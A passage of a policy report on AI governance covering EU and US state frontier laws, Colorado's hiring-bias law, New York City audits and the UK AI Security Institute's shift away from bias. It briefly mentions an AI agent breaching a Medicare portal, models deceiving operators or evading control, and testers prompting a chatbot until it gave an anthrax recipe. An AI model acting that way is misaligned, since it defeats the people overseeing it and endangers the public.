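Civil-society groups, including the digital-rights organisation CDT Europe, objected that the third draft made it optional to assess most risks to fundamental rights. Their objection has some basis in the Act, whose definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and whose preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. There is also a practical objection, because if one flagship model ran thousands of hiring products, each vendor would see only its own results, and the model's developer might be the only company that could find and correct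 a bias common to all of them.

The argument from the definition is reasonable, but the argument that another part of the Act would deal with discrimination weakened in 2026, when the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties. Those duties were about a year away when the code came out. After the delay, they were set to start more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models.

### Three frontier laws in the United States

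California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follow it closely. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

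- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments brought it into line with California's law.

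The laws apply to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the demanding duties fall on "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would not be a frontier model in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* concludes that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly also be covered in Illinois if it operates there.

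The Illinois threshold includes computation from later fine-tuning, which partly solves the problem of open-weight models that cross the threshold only after release. A company that fine-tuned such a model past the threshold would probably count as a frontier developer, though with lighter duties if its revenue was small. The original developer would still have no duties.

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies. From 2027, when the act takes effect, the developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. However, the legislature did not set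 a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for failing to follow its own framework.

These definitions would exclude the hiring tool even if it unfairly rejected ten million people, because a lost job is not a death, an injury or damage to property. They also leave out many incidents that frontier specialists care about. In Illinois, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts only if a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. California's definition has the same parts and was already in force when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach under a rule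 like this only if the deception clause applied, which is doubtful.

There is little evidence yet on whether companies comply with the frontier laws. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Such disputes are likely whenever a company writes the standard that the state enforces.

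### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the most ambitious state law on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. Companies that used these systems also had to run risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked the legislature to revise it, and legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

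On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on constitutional grounds. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that on 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the case and the state's attorney general agreed to a temporary halt in enforcement. A judge approved the halt three days later. It protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

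On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions. The official text delays the repeal of the original act until 1 January 2027, although *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) describes that act as repealed before it took effect. The old duties therefore seem to have remained law from 30 June until the end of 2026, though the court's order prevented the state from enforcing them.

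The replacement covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. The hiring tool qualifies, because a recruiter reads only the applications that it scores highly. From January the chain would have to do the following:

- tell applicants that it uses the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough
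- within 30 days of a rejection, explain in plain language what part the tool played
- let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data
- offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Almost any company could have used the last phrase to refuse a review. The rules the state adopted on 19 November limit this by requiring a company to justify its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

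The act still addresses discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly confirmed that vendors and employers can both be liable under existing discrimination law, and required courts to divide the fault between them. It also voided any contract term that shifts a company's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. If the hiring tool marks down women, its vendor cannot avoid liability because the chain agreed in their contract to pay. However, the applicant has to prove the discrimination afterwards, whereas the 2024 act would have required both companies to look for it beforehand.

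Federal pressure may have hastened Colorado's retreat, but it did not start it. Levi and Ghaemmaghami attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry, but doubts within the state predated the lawsuit. xAI (2026) notes in its own complaint that Polis, the attorney general and several other politicians asked for a delay in May 2025. That autumn, Polis convened the working group whose proposals became the new law.

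The new law also has critics on both sides. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. It pointed out that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind him later. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

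Even if a court allows enforcement, there may be little of it. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and until 2030 he must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. In Illinois, large frontier developers have to pay the state's costs of administering the law that covers them.

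xAI's challenge may continue against the replacement. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the old law or a new one. If that period runs from 19 November, it ends on 17 December.

### Hiring rules and how employers follow them

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, has a longer record than any of these laws. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants or employees only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

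The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Its main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. When the hiring tool passed 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, group B's impact ratio was 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could publish a ratio of 0.4 and continue to use the tool. But publishing it would give evidence to any applicant who wanted to sue under ordinary discrimination law. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500, and an employer with a bad audit might prefer to risk that than publish the results.

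For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not have used automated hiring tools. The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The paper calls the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

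An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that the city couldn't tell whether companies were complying either. The department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had also received only two complaints in two years. Applicants may not know that software scored them, so enforcement based on complaints was unlikely to work well.

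California regulates hiring tools mainly through older law. Since October 2025, regulations under its employment discrimination statute have made clear that employers are responsible for discriminatory automated systems and must keep the relevant records for four years. Rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems may fall outside these rules because the privacy law covers only certain businesses. Illinois addresses the two sets of concerns in separate statutes. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and SB 315 does not mention such discrimination.

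The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | What the rules attach to | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Listed uses and regulated products | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose rules** | Models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | In force | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
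| **California SB 53** | Models above 10^26 operations | In force | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Models above 10^26 operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Models above 10^26 operations | Starts 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Colorado SB 26-189** | Decisions about individuals | Starts 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted by a court | $20,000 per violation |
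| **New York City Local Law 144** | Hiring and promotion tools | In force | $1,500 per violation |

The penalties are hard to compare because Colorado's consumer-protection law counts a separate violation for each consumer. A company that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could in principle owe $20 million.

### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, which would have blocked state laws on both frontier AI and the use of AI in hiring. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

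President Trump's executive order of December 2025 was more selective. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws but singled out only Colorado's, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. A leaked draft had also attacked California's frontier law as based on speculation, but the signed order omitted that passage. The Justice Department then joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes.

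The administration has preferred to reach agreements with frontier developers. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) contrasts Colorado's enforceable law with the voluntary accord on safety controls and outside evaluation that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer can also satisfy Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal standard that the state's emergency agency recognises as substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also barred its cities from regulating frontier AI themselves, so Chicago could not pass a frontier counterpart to Local Law 144.

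The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. This argument applies better to hiring laws than to frontier laws. On hiring, Colorado requires explanations, New York City requires audits and California relies on other duties, whereas the three frontier laws are nearly uniform. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), legislators estimate that the three states with frontier laws account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, which would make their rules close to a national standard. A wish for uniformity also cannot explain the executive order's objection to Colorado's law, because that objection was to what the law required and would have applied equally to a single national ban on algorithmic discrimination.

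### Harms between the tracks

Some harms fall outside both kinds of law because they involve neither a listed decision nor a large enough disaster. For example, the frontier laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude the toxic-molecule model because it is not general-purpose, and the laws on listed decisions do not cover it because it makes no decisions about individuals.

Faulty benefits software that cuts off 300,000 households could also fall outside both kinds of law. Colorado's act lists "essential government services and public benefits," but the state's Department of Law has said that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The frontier laws would not cover the harm even if the software ran on a frontier model. Because they require a single incident, they also exclude the gradual damage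 in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

Political persuasion counts as a frontier governance concern in some jurisdictions but not in others. The EU code requires assessment of harmful manipulation, while the three American definitions of catastrophic risk omit it. Almost none of the rules cover job loss. Colorado's act, for example, would not help recruiters whom the retail chain replaced with AI agents, because no software had scored them.

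Legislators have filled some gaps with narrow rules. From 2 December 2026, the EU's Omnibus bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent. The ban covers sexual deepfakes without classifying them as discrimination or as a frontier risk. Colorado passed a separate act on chatbots, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). Legislators can pass a narrow law quickly and specify exactly what it prohibits, but someone has to notice each new harm first.

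### Duties that serve both

A few legal duties help with both sets of concerns. The most practical one is for developers to inform the companies that use their systems. Colorado's act requires developers to describe a system's known harmful uses and limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor it. The EU requires something similar from developers of general-purpose models. An employer needs this information to avoid rejecting applicants unfairly, and a hospital needs it to decide how much access to give an AI agent.

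Colorado's act may have a weakness. It excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use prohibit such decisions. A manager who pastes job applications into such a chatbot and asks for a ranking probably "intends" that use, so the exclusion should not protect the employer. But the chatbot's developer could argue that it had prohibited the use and owed the employer no documentation.

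Independent audits could also serve both purposes. Illinois prohibits financial ties between a frontier developer and its auditor, except payment that does not depend on the result. The same rule would suit auditors of hiring software. Both kinds of audit have a similar limit. An Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, and a New York City auditor of hiring software calculates ratios that employers are not required to meet.

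Whistleblower protection is more divided than it needs to be. The Illinois General Assembly passed an act that protects employees who deal with critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. An engineer at the same company who found that its model marked down Black applicants would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers the two sets of concerns more fully. It includes deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but also breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of systemic-risk models must report these incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If such a model caused unlawful rejections across Europe, its developer might have to report them, even though the code of practice had not required it to test for them.

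## How do public bodies and AI companies divide the work?

Much of the testing of frontier models happens outside these laws. The AI Security Institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers decide what the institute studies, and in February 2025 they removed bias from its remit.

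### The UK institute's first remit

The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave four likely subjects for early tests:

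- capabilities that attackers could use, such as help with cyber-crime or weapons
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control, for example through a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

DSIT expected to study some of the social effects after models were released, using incident reports and usage data. This work is closer to a fairness audit than to a capability evaluation. The department also suggested the institute might build tools for finding bias in training data.

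The AI Safety Institute began some of this work. It recruited Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its research on social effects, and invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

The institute never had the power to act on its results, whether they concerned bias or weapons. DSIT said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. When ministers dropped bias from its work, people treated unfairly by AI systems lost a possible source of evidence but no legal protection.

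### Why ministers dropped bias

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. But in the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

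Both statements could be true only if bias had never been much of a priority. Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, largely took that position, telling Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This is partly fair, since security was prominent from the start and the founding paper only listed bias among the things the institute would "likely" test. But bias was still on that list, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had used it as an example of what the institute was for.

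Kyle gave his reasons in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched public expectations of such a body, though he cited no evidence of those expectations. He also pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. He argued that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant programme, and through its work on AI assurance, which means testing and auditing systems to show whether people can trust them.

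This division of labour is defensible. As DSIT pointed out in 2023, testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent requires secret knowledge that only governments hold. A university or a private auditor could test whether a model marks down women's job applications, because that requires no secret knowledge. A small institute short of specialists might sensibly do the work nobody else can, provided somebody else does the rest.

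That was the main worry at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the agency's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He was unsure whether ministers still had a plan for such harms. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change another downgrade of ethics.

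Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, objected instead to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and her statement did not mention bias. She was worried because frontier models have security flaws and may leak sensitive data to an adversary. She argued that a superficial check carried out in the name of security could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready for military use. She wanted evaluation to be independent and kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name, though the agreement concerned public services and research.

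Some people suspected a diplomatic motive. Meyer thought the change was part of a British strategy to align with President Trump, since the UK had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. The timing fits, but Kyle does not mention American policy in his letter, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the beginning.

### What the institute has studied since

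In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of two years of testing. The report covers more than 30 systems and six areas: cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. The work on societal impacts and loss of control contradicts Meyer's earlier claim that the renamed institute was no longer watching social risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control.

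The social research is mostly about how models influence people. The AI Security Institute found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and its survey on companionship had 2,028 participants. In an online community of people who use AI companions, it saw negative posts rise sharply during service outages, and some users described what sounded like withdrawal. On politics, the institute found that the factors that make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it also found that people who used AI in realistic settings might not come to believe more misinformation than people who searched the internet.

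The institute does not list discrimination among its subjects, but it kept loneliness and emotional dependence, which have little to do with national security. So the limits that ministers set in 2025 do not separate security issues from social ones. A body that can survey 2,000 people about their chatbots could also test whether the same chatbots rank job applicants unfairly, which suggests that bias was left out for political or organisational reasons, not for lack of suitable methods.

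The institute's security work has grown quickly. The AI Security Institute says it had over 100 technical staff by 2026. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of its experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, on top of the £360 million it had already provided, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

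Money does not guarantee access, though. In September 2026 the institute disclosed that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to anyone outside the United States. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology could not be sure how long any arrangement would last. Uncertain access is a larger problem for frontier testing than for research on bias, because anyone can test a chatbot for bias once it is on sale.

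### What became of the work on bias

Kyle's letter presented the Fairness Innovation Challenge as part of his department's work on bias. The programme ended the following month. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) records that it gave four projects a total of a little over £465,000, roughly 0.1% of the about £480 million that the government has given or promised the institute. That comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because regulators with their own budgets also work on discrimination, but the programme was still far too small to replace a permanent team.

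One project tested how nine language models rank job applicants. The researchers generated CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, then asked each model to rank the candidates for four jobs, 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. For example, one model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a senior software engineering job.

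An auditor who looked only at averages could miss a model that steers men and women into different jobs. Suppose a model shortlists 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men who apply to be shop managers, and the reverse for accountants. If 100 women and 100 men apply for each job, the model shortlists half of each sex overall and so satisfies demographic parity. The retail chain would need separate figures for each job to detect the difference.

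In another project, researchers at King's College London found that a program for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital did worse for patients with short medical records, including younger people and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in the training data, because hospitals had been less likely to identify their cardiac arrests. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians then agreed with its results in about 90 per cent of test cases. This is a small piece of evidence that developers can make a system fairer without making it less useful.

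The second programme that Kyle named, AI assurance, continued, but its new money went mostly to frontier concerns. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), ministers planned a profession of AI auditors, who could test for bias among other things. They also announced an £11 million fund to help people identify and address the risks of "high-capability AI systems". A central part of that fund is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, with £10.5 million from the government (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the laboratory leads the programme's innovation and measurement work together with the AI Security Institute, although assurance was one of the two programmes that were supposed to cover bias in the institute's place.

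The government had also broken up its main team on the subject a month before Kyle wrote. The team was set up in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and was by then called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its work on the public sector went to the Government Digital Service and its work on assurance went to a unit for AI opportunities. The aim was to put specialists close to the people introducing AI.

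It is unclear how much of the work continued after the move. Asked in October 2025 how many people still did it, the minister gave no current figure. He replied that the unit had once had about 33 full-time staff and that the department had since disbanded it as a separate directorate (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). He also said that there was no direct equivalence between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service, which is hard to reconcile with the unit's own account of where its public-sector team had gone.

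The Government Digital Service (GDS) has since set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. Its members explained in GDS's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the panel is not a governance body and cannot offer assurance about whether public bodies are using AI responsibly. In May 2026 Murray told Parliament that officials were moving effort from the government's Data and AI Ethics Framework to a new National Data Library, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). The ethical guidance stayed online, and departments still had to adopt a standard for publishing records of the algorithms they use.

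Then, in July, the prime minister moved all of the department's functions to other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* places the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing department. The fact sheet does not list a department for AI assurance or for work on bias. Both presumably went somewhere, but 17 months after Kyle's letter an outsider could no longer tell who was in charge of either.

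The Equality Act still protects a British applicant whom the hiring tool rejects unfairly, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office both say that AI remains a concern. In one respect bias is better covered than frontier risk, because the regulators responsible for it have legal powers and the institute does not. But Britain lost a team inside government whose main job was to find out how often AI systems discriminate and what to do about it.

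### The American institute

The United States made a similar change a few months later, in June 2025. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. The Indian Express puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million.

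US federal policy on bias went further than Britain's by changing what officials mean by "bias". President Biden's 2023 executive order included protections in areas that affect civil liberties, but Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risk in which "harmful bias" meant roughly what it means in AI ethics. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from that guide. An executive order that month required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

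An official taking the older approach to bias would ask whether a hiring tool disadvantages Black applicants, while one taking the newer approach would ask whether a developer has tuned a chatbot to favour a political view. A model could pass either test and fail the other. British ministers told one institute to leave work on discrimination to others, whereas the American government came to treat some efforts against discrimination as a source of bias. It objected to Colorado's 2024 law on the same grounds.

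### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits widened their agenda while the institutes narrowed their work to security. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about the safety of frontier models. Its declaration mentioned fairness, bias mitigation and privacy only in a general list that preceded its discussion of frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk.

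The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the title no longer mentioned safety. Its declaration referred to inclusive AI and to narrowing digital divides. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer reports that many people thought the language about inclusion made an American signature impossible. The British government gave other reasons for refusing to sign. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

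India hosted the next meeting in Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and its working groups covered skills, inclusion and access to computing as well as safe and trusted AI. According to the AI Security Institute, the government institutes met separately shortly beforehand as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety".

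The wider agenda did less for AI ethics than it might seem. At Paris and Delhi, inclusion largely meant who gets to use and build AI. That matters a great deal to a country without data centres, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know why a program rejected her, because governments can agree to share technology without agreeing to audit it.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

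The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads for the governments involved. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bias had its own section under malfunctions, next to loss of control. Privacy, copyright, environmental damage and market concentration came under systemic risks.

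A month later Kyle cited the report to justify the renamed institute's interest in models that might themselves become dangerous. He did not mention that the same chapter also classed bias as a malfunction. A minister can accept a report's findings on one risk and assign another to a different team, but the report did not separate the two risks as he did.

The second edition moved closer to his position. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe its subject as the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Trowers & Hamlins (2026), a law firm, calls this a narrower focus, and summarises the three categories as follows:

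- misuse, which includes deepfakes, influence campaigns, cyber threats and weapons
- malfunctions, meaning unreliable and invented answers
- systemic risks, meaning effects on jobs and on human decision-making

Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment are missing from this list. The list is short and also leaves out loss of control, so it proves little about what the authors discuss in passing, but the four older subjects do seem to have become less prominent. Jobs and human decision-making remained, much as persuasion and emotional dependence remained at the British institute. In both places, social effects that were new or growing stayed within the subject, while discrimination, which researchers had documented for years, did not.

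Leaving bias out may be a sensible way to avoid repeating settled findings. Bengio and colleagues had over 100 contributors and full control over the content, and nothing suggests that a government told them to omit it. But ministers may treat a report on AI safety as a list of the risks that matter. A risk that is no longer emerging can still do harm, and bias in hiring software has not become less common just because the evidence for it is old.

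### What can hold back a release

Companies divide the work in a similar way to governments. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have often included a bias benchmark called BBQ. In a typical question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi with a phone, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable with the technology. The passage gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype.

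The card reports the score, but usually no decision depends on it. For dangerous capabilities, the developer has said in advance what it will do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

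OpenAI, for example, delayed and restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra under its highest danger level, Critical, but did not keep the model off the market. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it officially designated Astra Critical, the first time it had done so for any model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began a wider release of a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

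A bias test result could not have had the same effect under that framework, because discrimination is not one of the capabilities it tracks. Silva's findings on developers' frameworks suggest that this omission is normal. If an agent built on Astra ranked women below men for engineering jobs, OpenAI might well try to fix the problem, but it had not publicly committed to delaying the model until it did.

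Developers have a fair reason to treat the two differently, because they can correct a biased model after release but cannot recall stolen weights. That does not justify having no threshold for bias. The British CV experiment cost a share of £465,000 and needed only made-up applicants, so a developer could run a similar test before every release and promise to act if the gap between groups exceeded a stated size.

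The frontier commitments are also less binding than they may seem. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Trowers & Hamlins, but the International AI Safety Report describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain because they get little outside review and companies keep voluntary promises unevenly. OpenAI, for example, sets its own capability levels and decides when a model has reached them.

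### Company teams

Companies have also closed or merged teams that worked on ethics. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team that year, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded a safety team, which it had set up to work out how to control systems much smarter than people.

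The work may continue after a team is closed. Meta moved most of its team to groups that build generative AI, explaining that specialists do more good close to the product. The British government later gave much the same explanation for splitting up its own unit. That can be true, since engineers are more likely to listen to a colleague who works beside them than to a committee. But a specialist who reports to a product's manager has less freedom to say that the product should not launch. Splitting up a team also makes it difficult for outsiders to find out how many people still do the work, as the member of Parliament who asked Murray for a number discovered.

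## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

When British ministers dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's work, they did what many AI ethics researchers had feared. The distraction argument is that concern about future AI catastrophe takes attention, money or political effort from harms that AI already causes. As early as 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the related point that the stories in books like Nick Bostrom's are vivid and easy to talk about but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk.

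### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached a wide public through an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter gave mixed reasons for the pause, asking whether machines should spread propaganda and take over every job, and also whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

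The first work cited in the letter's notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that criticised large language models for reproducing the prejudices in their training text and for producing fluent language without understanding it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (DAIR, 2023).

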